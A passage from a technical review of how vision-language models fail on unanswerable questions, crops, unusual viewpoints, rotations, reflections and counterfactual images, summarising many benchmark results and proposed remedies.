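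GPT-4o did best on the unanswerable questions and worst on the answerable ones, so part of its success comes from a general tendency to treat questions as unanswerable. GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, recognised unanswerable questions slightly less often than random guessing would. Yet the models did well when asked whether the target was visible, so they could often tell that an object was hidden but answered questions about it anyway.

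A study of videos points to the same gap between the information in a model's internal states and its answers. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of physics videos. In each pair, one change, such as something blocking the view, makes the outcome impossible to determine. To score well, a model must answer when the outcome can be determined and abstain when it can't. The best of 16 models scored only 0.292, but probes of the models' internal states could detect whether a question was answerable. Given one video of each type, the best probe would pick the unanswerable one about 91% of the time.

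Pramono and colleagues also altered this internal signal in a single layer, which made models abstain more or less often. So the signal can affect the answer, but it usually has too little influence. Models also recognised impossible questions about four times as readily when the problem was in the text as when visual evidence was missing.

Whether a model abstains also depends on the type of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) withheld the pictures entirely. Three of four open models never said they couldn't answer. The fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused to answer 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting.

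Prompts can make a model more cautious but also less accurate on answerable questions. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to check first whether the target was visible and the viewpoint reliable, its score on unanswerable questions rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its score on answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Further training worked better, improving both scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Models can also be too cautious. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) uses pairs of photographs of everyday scenes that differ by one small change, such as a laundry basket that is just outside the frame in one and inside it in the other. The model has to judge a claim such as "the basket is visible" as true or false, or abstain. All 300 questions in the main score have a definite answer, but GPT-5 abstained on 78 of them and was right on 85.1% of the rest. GPT-4o abstained on only 16 and was right almost as often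 on the rest, at 83.1%. The prompt told models not to guess, which may have made GPT-5 overcautious.

Tripathi also asks models why something isn't visible. A reason is more useful than a bare refusal because it helps the user fix the problem. They can point the camera elsewhere if the object is outside the frame, move whatever is blocking it, or step closer if it is too far away. The main score covers only the judgement, though, so a model can score well while giving the wrong reason.

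To ask for another view, a model must notice that the current one is inadequate and know which view would be better. Zhang and colleagues tested this with pairs of objects that were in full view, but from an angle that made their sizes misleading. When asked to choose the most informative of five views, GPT-5.4 did so 70.9% of the time. In a second test, it had to answer from the misleading view or decline, and it could choose another view only if it declined. It succeeded in 28.5% of cases, about the same as random guessing. It declined only 16.7% of the time but, judging by the figures, then chose the right view in about three quarters of those cases, so its main weakness was in noticing that it needed another view.

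### Cropping as a remedy

A crop from the original picture, like the tiles in Vohra and Xu's tests, can restore detail lost to shrinking. In *Look Where It Counts*, Tiwari, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of crop matters. They reduced each picture to at most 1,280 pixels and gave it to Qwen3-VL-8B with a crop. Their method tries 16 crops from a grid and keeps the one for which the model's probabilities concentrate most strongly on one answer. It doesn't require the correct answer or the object's location.

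The table shows accuracy, in percent, on 115 questions about the attributes of small objects and 76 about the relative position of objects.

| Crop added to the full picture | Attributes | Relative position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 75.0 |
| Centre | 68.7 | 76.3 |
| Random | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| Least decisive | 67.8 | 64.5 |
| Most decisive (the method) | 85.2 | 80.3 |
| Tight crop around the marked objects | 100.0 | 72.4 |

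On attribute questions, the selected crop raised accuracy from 70.4% to 85.2%, while a random crop gave 71.4%, so extra pixels don't help unless they show the right place. The selected crop included the target 80% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. With a tight crop around the object, the model answered every attribute question correctly, so its errors on the shrunken pictures came from lost detail rather than poor reasoning.

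The model answered 80.3% of relative-position questions correctly with the selected crop and 72.4% with the tight one. Tiwari and colleagues say the tight crop destroys context that these questions need, but the model still had the full picture. It may have relied too much on the close-up, which makes it harder to tell where things are in the scene. The difference is only six questions out of 76, so it could partly be chance.

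### When a crop causes an error

A crop can also mislead a model that was right without it. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is shown a street scene and asked, "What is prohibited when driving on the street?" With only the full picture, the model correctly answers "speeding". When a close-up of a sign that reads "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN!" is added, it answers "slow down". It has read the sign correctly but given the recommended action instead of the prohibited one. The model still has the full picture, so no evidence is missing, but the close-up makes a few words so prominent that the model repeats them instead of answering the question.

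Shen and colleagues therefore add a crop only when the model is unsure. The model first answers from the full picture, and the program averages the probabilities of the words in that answer. If the average is below a threshold, the model tries again with a crop. On A-OKVQA, which tests general knowledge about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 71.44% without crops, 71.96% with a crop every time and 73.10% with the selective rule. The rule used a crop for only 32.4% of questions and halved the running time.

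The gain in accuracy is less certain than the time saved. The 73.10% comes from the best of three thresholds that the researchers tuned on data from this benchmark. A fixed threshold gave 72.05%, hardly better than always cropping. A rule based on confidence also doesn't correct confident errors, and some models made many of these in the earlier tests of small details.

Another approach is to train a small program to decide whether a crop would help and where to make it. *Learning to Look Again* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) created the training data by giving a model the same question with and without various crops and measuring how much each crop raised the probability of the correct answer. Of 58,311 training questions about text, documents and charts, 23,542 had a crop that clearly helped. For another 13,679, even the best crop did little or made things worse. The useful crops differed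 between models, so the researchers repeated the procedure for each model.

With this program, InternVL2.5-8B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 52.3 to 64.3. Zhu and colleagues found that the crops corrected 107 errors and introduced 27, so even well-chosen crops cause some errors. These counts probably cover only a sample, because a net gain of 80 answers is too small to explain the reported improvement.

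The program can also widen a crop to include the context needed to answer the question, such as the unit beside a number, the axis next to a bar in a chart, or the label of a field in a form. On the restaurant receipt, the wider crop would show the word "Total" as well as 18.40.

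## Unusual angles, rotations, reflections and refraction

A photograph can show a whole object in sharp focus and still hide its shape, because a camera flattens the surfaces that face it and doesn't capture the others. A framed painting, for example, looks like a wide rectangle from the front and a thin strip from the side.

The side view of the painting, which shows only a strip, is an accidental viewpoint, meaning that the camera lines up with an object in a way that hides its three-dimensional structure. A rare viewpoint, such as a chair seen from below, is one that seldom occurs in a model's training data. The picture of the chair may contain plenty of evidence, and more training on such pictures could help. But training can't restore the front of the painting, so a model that sees only the strip has to guess, admit that it can't tell, or ask for another view.

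An object's position can also mislead, even when its shape is clear. An object's size in a photograph is roughly proportional to its real size divided by its distance from the camera, so a 10-metre boat 100 metres away would look as long as a 100-metre ship a kilometre away. In TruthfulVQA's aerial photograph, a small boat looks as large as a ship. This effect requires a slanting view, because from directly overhead both vessels would be about equally far away and the boat would look small. A model can still work out the real sizes from windows, people on deck or the vessels' positions on the water.

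A picture like this tests this ability only if the question depends on size. In another example from Fang and colleagues, a man looks much smaller than a girl because he is farther away, but the question is how many people are in the picture. A model can answer "two" without judging distance.

### Viewpoint instability

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied accidental and rare views in nine vision foundation models, general-purpose image encoders that other systems build on. One of them was CLIP, the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5. The researchers used computer renderings of 8,200 household products, each from 72 angles five degrees apart, and real videos of about 19,000 objects. For each view v, they measured how much the encoder's features change when the camera moves slightly:

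instability(v) = average of d(f(v), f(u)) over all neighbouring views u,

where f(v) stands for the features of view v and d is the cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They labelled the top 3% of scores for each encoder as unstable, then had a program divide the unstable views into two groups. One group turned out to consist largely of accidental views and the other of rare ones.

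CLIP then had to match each rendering to the name of a product category. The right name was among its top five choices for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of rare ones and 3.0% of accidental ones. In the real videos, its first choice was right for 78.6% of stable views, 68.5% of rare ones and 48.4% of accidental ones.

However, the groups are imprecise. On average, 78.3% of an encoder's labels matched a human annotator's judgement of which views were accidental. CLIP's labels matched least often, at 68.8%. In the real videos, the unstable views also included blurred pictures and objects briefly hidden behind others, so the angle alone doesn't explain those losses.

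Accidental views also keep more information than the 3.0% suggests. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's features named the product correctly in 63.2% of accidental views and 89.6% of stable ones. Some of that accuracy could come from a shortcut. If most thin strips in the training set were paintings, the classifier could learn to call every thin strip a painting.

The encoders agreed moderately on which views were accidental but very little on which were rare. This makes sense because geometry determines the accidental views, while the rare ones depend on each encoder's training data. The instability score also doesn't measure the chance of error. An encoder that misread the underside of a chair in the same way from every nearby angle would have a low score.

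The study included one full vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 mistook a dresser seen from an accidental viewpoint for a book, and a mattress seen from a rare viewpoint for a computer. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the second mistake to training data that contains many more closed laptops than mattresses seen from that angle. The wider comparison of captions is weaker evidence because LLaVA-1.5 also wrote the reference captions, after the researchers told it what the object was.

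Later work has hardly tested newer models on accidental views. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) even shifts its cameras by 10 degrees to avoid perfectly aligned views. *PROGRESSLM* (2026), which asks models to judge from pictures how far a task has progressed, tests a more ordinary change of viewpoint. Most models did substantially worse when the camera view differed from the one in the demonstration. Reasoning before answering helped strong models such as GPT-5 only modestly, and often lowered their scores when the views were the same.

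### Flips and rotations

A vertical flip preserves all of a picture's detail, yet in VLM-RobustBench it lowered the nine models' scores on MMBench by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Of the 42 other alterations at their highest severity, only "upsample", elastic distortion and zoom blur did more harm. The loss was 4.2 points on MMMU-Pro, where the images matter less. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models have a strong bias towards upright pictures.

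That is probably part of the explanation, but a flip can also change the correct answer. If a lamp hangs above a table, a vertical flip puts it below. Saxena and colleagues kept the original questions and answers, so a model that correctly described the flipped picture would be marked wrong. A vertical flip also mirrors any text, which a 180-degree rotation would not.

The results for horizontal flips suggest that these problems matter. A mirrored photograph of a street or a dog usually looks natural, so expectations about up and down should have little effect. The models still lost 6.9 points on MMBench and 3.6 on MMMU-Pro. Mirrored writing and questions about left and right could explain much of this loss. A fairer test would update the answer key after each flip and report results for pictures containing text separately.

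VLM-RobustBench gives much less information about rotation and perspective change. It rotates pictures by at most 30 degrees, and neither alteration was among the five most harmful for any model on MMBench. Even the strongest versions therefore lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by no more than 5.7 points and InternVL3.5-4B's by no more than 12.7. On MMMU-Pro, rotation was among the five most harmful alterations for a few models, lowering their scores by 1.5 to 3.4 points. The perspective change warps the finished picture, as if someone had photographed a print from an angle. It doesn't show another side of the object, so it can't replace a test in which the camera moves.

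In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models directly how far a picture had been turned. They rotated each of 300 photographs counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and gave the four angles as options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99 | 51 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini Flash | 100 | 30 | 72 | 44 |
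| GPT-4o | 99 | 69 | 93 | 19 |

The paper's text gives the Gemini version as 2.0, but its table gives it as 2.5.

GPT-4o usually recognised upside-down pictures but did badly on sideways ones, averaging 44% across the two sideways angles. The other two models did worse. These scores are no evidence that the models can tell the two directions apart, because a model that recognised every sideways picture but always named the same direction would be right at one angle and wrong at the other, averaging 50%. When Gemini Flash wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 30% to 63% at 90 degrees but fell from 44% to 19% at 270 degrees, so most of the gain came from favouring 90 degrees over 270.

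On a smaller set of 50 photographs, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably distinguish the two sideways positions either. People averaged more than 97% at every angle, but the researchers had removed any photograph that at least two of three people misjudged. The models may be confusing the names of the directions rather than the pictures. A model that can't name the rotation may still recognise what a sideways photograph shows, so these scores don't measure how often rotation causes wrong answers to other questions.

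Training on other rotated pictures greatly improved recognition of upside-down ones, but for sideways pictures, any gain at one of the two angles came with a loss at the other. Niu and colleagues had more success with a method that uses the models' skill at recognising upright pictures. A program turns the picture to each of the four positions, asks the model about each version, subtracts the added rotation from each answer and takes a majority vote. This helped weaker models considerably, but it takes four requests per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

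### Camera changes in robot-control models

Some of the largest effects of viewpoint appear in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the conditions in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They summarise the result as a fall in success from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, including a different camera position or starting pose.

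Changing only the camera affected some models much more than others. Of ten models, six succeeded more than 90% of the time under the original conditions. When the researchers moved the outside camera or changed its field of view, three of the six fell below 30%: π0 from 94.2% to 15.8%, UniVLA from 95.2% to 4.3%, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera from 95.3% to 16.8%. The other three fell to between 57% and 60%. One of these was the standard OpenVLA-OFT, which also receives pictures from a camera on the robot's wrist. The wrist camera stayed in place relative to the hand, which probably explains most of the difference between the two versions.

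*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for this fragility. The camera records the scene from its own position, but the model must express each movement relative to the robot's base. If the camera faces the robot from the same place throughout training, the model can learn, for example, that an object on the left of the picture requires a movement to the robot's right. After the camera moves around the table, an object in the same part of the picture may require a forward movement, so the model can reach in the wrong direction even when it recognises the object correctly.

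The robot results don't transfer directly to question answering, because a question such as "What colour is the cup?" doesn't require this conversion. Developers also typically adapt a robot model to a narrow set of demonstrations, which it may memorise, whereas a general vision-language model learns from pictures taken at many different angles. Fei and colleagues found that robot models succeeded much less often when the target object was moved, and that when told to pick up tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, they tended to go for the soup anyway. Finally, an error of a few centimetres can ruin a grasp, while an answer can be right without such precision. The robot results are more relevant to questions that do require a conversion between viewpoints, such as which object is to the left of a person facing the camera.

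Several methods from 2026 make robot models less dependent on the camera:

- **Redrawing the view.** Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCamVLA*, convert each picture from the new camera into the view that the model knows from training. In simulation, this raised the average success of π0.5, a successor to π0, from 69.9% to 94.5% without retraining it. Training π0.5 on many camera positions gave 87.2%. The redrawing requires the exact positions of both the old and the new camera.
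- **Estimating the camera's position.** Li and colleagues train a model to predict movements from the camera's point of view, along with the camera's position relative to the robot. A fixed calculation then converts the movements, so nobody has to measure where the camera is.
- **Training on pairs of views.** *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) shows a model the same moment from two cameras and trains it to choose consistent actions. Success under LIBERO-Plus camera changes rose from 16.8% to 87.2%. Ordinary training on the same pairs reached 79.8%, so most of the gain came from the more varied pictures.

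On a real robot, Li and colleagues' method raised π0's average success but did not reduce the number of percentage points lost when the camera was moved 15 degrees from its usual position. Success rose from 63.3% to 79.0% with the camera in its usual position and from 16.0% to 29.3% with the camera moved. Moving the camera therefore lowered success by about 50 points with the method and 47 without it.

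Progress on other changes doesn't always carry over to camera changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all LIBERO-Plus changes but only 60.9% on camera changes, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which describes movements in a frame that depends on the observed scene, reaches 69.7%.

### Mirrors, shadows and refraction

A mirror adds a second, reversed view of part of a scene. It can reveal the back of an object, but it can also make one chair look like two or a wall look like an open room.

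In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models on 1,011 photographs of mirrors, windows, water, screens and other reflective surfaces. The 14,140 questions cover whether an object is visible directly or only in a reflection, which real object a reflection belongs to, where objects are, and whether a movement risks a collision. The models made consistent errors in all four areas. The researchers gave the models the outlines of the reflective surfaces, so the errors can't be explained by a failure to find those surfaces. Some may come from a general weakness with spatial questions, which also affects scenes without mirrors.

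Each photograph comes with a depth map, which records how far away each point is. For a reflected object, a depth camera measures the light's path to the mirror and on to the object, so the map shows space behind the glass where there may be a solid wall. A robot that trusted such a map might try to drive through the mirror. Adding these maps did not consistently help, and it severely worsened judgements of collision risk.

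Some models can use a reflection as evidence. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and Lepri, 2026) tests models that control a simulated body and see only from its first-person view. Each model must use a mirror to learn a hidden feature of its body, then choose the matching target. To rule out shortcuts, the researchers also removed the mirror, blocked the reflection or added misleading cues. Mainly the stronger models succeeded. Weaker ones often looked in the mirror but missed the relevant feature or mistook the reflection for someone else.

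There is little evidence on shadows and refraction. LIBERO-Plus changes shadows together with the brightness, colour and direction of the light, so its results don't show the effect of shadows alone. TruthfulVQA puts its image of a spoon in water in the perspective restriction category, but that whole category has only about 620 images, and an overall score for it would mostly reflect problems other than refraction.

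Tests of refraction also need a control. A model that answers "straight" for a spoon in water may be accounting for how water bends light, or it may be relying on the fact that spoons are usually straight. A better test would also show a bent spoon in water, and include photographs of both spoons out of water to check that the model can distinguish them.

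## Altered objects and fake features

The simplest way to forge an object in an image is to change the number of its parts, as with a five-legged puma, an aeroplane without engines or the six-fingered hands in VIA-Bench. An editor can also replace a part with something foreign, or give an animal a feature of another species, such as wings on a horse. Other forgeries show something physically impossible, such as raw eggs on a clothesline, or disguise a surface, such as a floor painted to look like a pit.

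TruthfulVQA classifies some substituted parts as information hiding and others as feature forgery. In both categories, the model is likely to make a similar error, naming what usually belongs there even though the substitute is in full view.

A forged object, like a picture that distorts size, tests a model only if the question depends on the forgery. Fang and colleagues found that models generally did relatively poorly on information hiding and information forgery. They don't name feature forgery, which they also call "feature fabrication", among these weak categories, perhaps because a model can answer some of the questions in that category without noticing the forgery.

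The question also needs a clear answer. Vo and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, ViLP, for showing horses with humps and asking "Which animal in the image stores fat in its humps?" A horse with humps is arguably no longer a horse, so a model could see the picture correctly and still be marked wrong. Counting questions avoid most of these problems, so the most detailed evidence concerns extra and missing parts.

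### One change to a familiar subject

A counterfactual image shows a familiar subject with one expected fact changed. Vo and colleagues built a benchmark, VLMBias, mostly from such images. Image generators added a leg to 91 animals and altered the logos of five car and shoe brands. Scripts drew the flags, boards, grids and optical illusions. The benchmark has 464 pictures, each in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

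The researchers tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures, so they had learned the usual facts. The table shows their average results on the test images, in percent.

| Subject | Change | Correct | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 | 94.1 |
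| Brand logos | A changed number of stripes, circles or other elements | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| Optical illusions | Half unaltered, half with the true answer reversed | 50.9 | 49.1 |
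| Average | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The average of 17.05% overstates how well the models did, because the illusions have yes/no questions on which guessing would score 50%. Without the illusions, the average would be about 11%. The researchers invented the patterns in the patterned grids, so no model could have learned them in training. Even so, 56% of the wrong answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells. A pattern within a picture can evidently mislead a model much as knowledge from training does.

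Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy fell from 100% on the original pictures to 25.11% on the altered ones. This is weaker evidence than the counts because the correct answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered pictures. A model that always said "yes" would have scored 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pictures.

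GPT-5, which the researchers tested later, reached 30.72% on the counting questions. Much of the improvement came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%. It counted legs correctly for only 4.8% of the animals.

### What happens without the background

Vo and colleagues removed the background to find out what triggers the expected answer. They used a program to isolate the target in the photographs, and scripts to remove or redraw the surroundings in the drawings. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, while the share of expected answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

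The researchers conclude that the background makes the model more likely to give the familiar answer. A further test supports this conclusion, as writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. The surroundings and the name both help a model recognise the subject, and recognising it appears to lead the model to give the usual number.

But even when the models stopped giving the expected answer, they often miscounted. Expected answers fell by about 41 points while correct ones rose by only 21, so answers that were neither grew from about 7% to 27%.

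Cutting out the target may also help by making small parts easier to find, especially a logo on a car. But size alone probably explains little of the gain, because enlarging the whole picture from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised accuracy by less than three points.

### CounterCount

*CounterCount* uses paired pictures, which allow a cleaner comparison. Google's image generator Nano-Banana made an ordinary picture of each subject, then edited it to change one count while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background. People checked every pair. The 379 subjects range from parrots and cars to currency symbols, and most of the counts are small, so that counting itself should be easy.

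Each question names the part and the subject, as in "How many legs does this parrot have?" The four options include the usual number and the altered one. The average accuracy of 16 models was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The models chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with the third expected if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random. Accuracy was 46.8% when models had to write the number themselves, so the multiple-choice format did not cause the problem.

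Many edits in CounterCount are conspicuous, such as a giraffe with five heads, whereas VLMBias adds a single leg that may be thin and partly hidden among the others. The difference between 49.5% on CounterCount and 17.05% on VLMBias therefore doesn't measure progress between the two sets of models.

The 16 models include recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. On the altered pictures, the open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.6% and 62.1%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. These results are for models with reasoning switched off, though people usually switch it on for hard questions. Switching it on for four open models raised their average score by 3.8 points.

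Within most of the open families, larger models did better, but larger Gemma-3 models did worse. Vo and colleagues had also found that larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models gave the expected answer more often than smaller ones. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how strongly a model relies on its priors.

Accuracy on altered pictures was 20% for insects and other crawling creatures but 82% for housing. One likely reason for the gap is that priors about crawling creatures are stronger, since every spider should have eight legs but a cottage can have one chimney or three. Crawling creatures also have more legs to count, and accuracy fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more, so weak counting probably contributes to their low score.

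Removing parts misled the models more often than adding them. The models gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with a missing part and 22–36% of those with an extra one. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook because nothing in the picture draws attention to it.

### Evidence that models hold but underuse

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the models quickly recognise a subject and recall its usual number, even though they have the visual evidence for the correct number. The researchers tried three ways to interrupt this shortcut.

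First, they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. This gain is much smaller than that from removing the background in VLMBias, perhaps because a sharp leg or feather is still enough to identify the animal.

Second, they warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they could see. This also raised the average by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People scored 97.5% without the warning and 97.8% with it.

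The third intervention changed the models' internal attention. The researchers had marked the counted parts in every picture, so they could measure how much attention those parts received as a model answered. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and in Gemma-3-4B they received 19.6% more. The extra attention may not have caused the right answers, because parts that stand out could both attract attention and be easy to count.

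They then increased the attention directly. A language model has many attention heads, each of which gives every token a score and converts the scores into shares of its attention. The researchers changed the scores of the image tokens as follows:

new score = old score + log α, for tokens on the counted parts

new score = old score + log β, for all other image tokens

Adding log α multiplies a token's weight by α. If the counted parts had 10% of a head's attention, setting α to 3 would raise their share to 25%, since 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. The other image tokens keep their weight when β = 1 and get none when β = 0. The researchers changed only the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that already focused best on the marked parts. Combined with two values of α and two of β, these three percentages gave 12 versions of the intervention.

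Accuracy on the altered pictures rose for all 14 open models, by 3.3 points on average, and the share of usual answers fell by 4.0 points. The accuracy gains ranged from 0.9 points (five pictures) for Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 points (32 pictures) for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The average gain uses the best of the 12 versions for each model, chosen on the same pictures used to measure the gain, so some of it is probably luck. Alzahrani and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. Although the intervention adds no pixels, it relies on a person having already marked where to look, so it is a diagnostic tool and not a practical remedy. A stronger test would compare it with an equal boost to another region of the picture.

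More attention doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles of an altered Audi logo and still answered "4".

They offer two other kinds of evidence that models can detect the change. First, a probe on the image encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy, while the full model answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged ones. The second kind comes from models that mark the location of each object they count. Moondream-2B, a very small model, lists the positions, and the length of the list is its answer. It counted the legs of 74.4% of the altered animals correctly, compared with an average of 2.1% for the five much larger models.

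Moondream's result shows that the extra legs are visible and that a model can find them when it has to answer with locations, but not that the larger models had located them too. Moondream scored only 1.8% on game boards and zero on patterned grids.

A close-up is another way to direct a model to the evidence. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models counterfactual images and either marked the altered region with a box or outline or supplied a crop or enlarged view of it. Crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several open models gained little or got worse on average. Without these aids, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, so the wording as well as the picture pushed the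 models towards the wrong answer.

### Parts that are no longer there

Removing parts from pictures can test models without asking them to count. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) erased one expected part, such as an aeroplane's engines, from each of 118 pictures and asked whether that part was "clearly visible", "visible but hard to see" or "not visible".

The researchers also gave the models a simulated object detector's output, always correctly reporting that it had not detected the part. In one condition the models received this report before their first answer, and in another they received it afterwards and answered again. The table shows the results on the edited pictures, in percent.

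| Model | Clearly visible | Hard to see | Not visible (correct) | Correct, report first | Correct, report after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9 | 1.7 | 75.4 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.1 | 2.5 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.2 | 9.3 | 58.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 16.9 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| GLM 4.6V | 46.6 | 0.8 | 52.5 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
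| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.3 | 24.6 | 49.2 | 61.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 29.7 | 22.0 | 48.3 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 51.7 | 0.8 | 47.5 | 64.4 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1 | 39.8 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 48.3 |

The same models scored between 93.2% and 98.3% on the unedited pictures. It was a little easier to score well on these, because both "clearly visible" and "hard to see" counted as correct. Random guessing would score 67% on them and 33% on the edited pictures.

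Models with similar accuracy failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy but was the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible. Most of its errors were "hard to see", which may express doubt, since the models had no way to answer "I can't tell". Qwen 3.5 Flash had nearly the same accuracy but called the missing part clearly visible in over half of the pictures.

The detector's report helped most of the models, though they still often claimed that the part was there. Guo and colleagues interpret this as resistance to outside evidence. Some resistance is reasonable, because real detectors miss things. OWLv2, one of the detectors they tested, found only 47.4% of the parts in the unedited pictures at its default setting. They also didn't give models a false report about a part that was present, so a model that improved could have either looked again or simply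 deferred to the tool.

Tools for cropping the picture and adjusting its contrast made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Flash gained four to five points, and Qwen 3.5 Plus gained nothing. In one case, a model cropped a picture to the tail of an aeroplane, where the horizontal stabiliser was plainly missing, but wrongly concluded that the crop had cut it off.

The dataset has 118 pictures, so each one counts for 0.85 points and small differences between models mean little. Guo and colleagues present the dataset as proof that the failure exists, not as a way to rank models.

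### Weak counting as a rival explanation

The three benchmarks share the explanation that the model detects the visual evidence but a prior overrides it. The main support is that wrong answers usually match what the prior would predict. As noted earlier, though, a model that failed to detect a fifth leg could also default to "four".

A better test removes the prior and checks whether the model then answers correctly. When LLaVA-OneVision was asked about plain rectangles, for which it has no usual number, it told four from five only 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weak counting is therefore a large part of the problem for this small model.

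Hints had a similar effect on o4-mini. Vo and colleagues showed it a normal and an altered animal with the correct counts, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It gave the usual number 13.0% of the time, down from 97.3%, but it was right only 8.3% of the time and gave some other wrong number in nearly four out of five cases. The same help raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 9.5% to 60.8%, so that model could apparently count many of the legs but had not done so by default.

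Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a systematic test in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They put worked examples in the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. A few examples should not teach a model to count legs if it can't already, but if it can count and is relying on recall instead, examples whose answers depend on looking at the picture may change its approach. The tasks covered legs, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, and the direction and position of objects.

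With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on pictures that contradict a prior expectation and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the first kind and lost 1.6 on the second. If the examples had only taught the answer format, scores should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture.

For leg counting, the 32B model gained 32.6 points on altered animals but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. The examples were balanced between ordinary and altered animals where possible, so they probably also made the model more likely to answer with unusual numbers. That alone would not help it pick the right unusual number, so most of the gain must still come from the picture.

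In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used an approximate decoding method to find image tokens that supported the usual answer, such as those that decoded to "peacock", and blocked them while the model answered. In Gemma-4-31B, accuracy on leg counting rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen other image tokens helped less on all five tasks and in both models. This is stronger evidence for the prior's influence than the attention experiment in CounterCount, because it includes a matched control and has a larger effect.

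In the same study, examples helped less when the altered animal had four or five legs than when it had fewer. For pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, examples gave no consistent benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy. Priors therefore seem to cause many of capable models' errors at small counts, while weak counting matters more as the number rises.

### Editing artefacts and unclear questions

Most altered photographs come from image generators, which can leave blurred joints or merged parts. If these flaws caused the models' errors, people should struggle too. Vo and colleagues tested this by briefly showing 78 people the animals. On altered pictures, participants were right 50.0% of the time after 0.2 seconds and 93.8% after two seconds. They also tended to give the usual number after only a glimpse, but looking slightly longer corrected most of these errors.

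The drawn pictures are further evidence against this explanation. Scripts produced the flags without any generator, and the five models still scored only 9.3% on them. The game boards are weaker evidence, because counting the 19 lines of a Go board is difficult even without a misleading prior.

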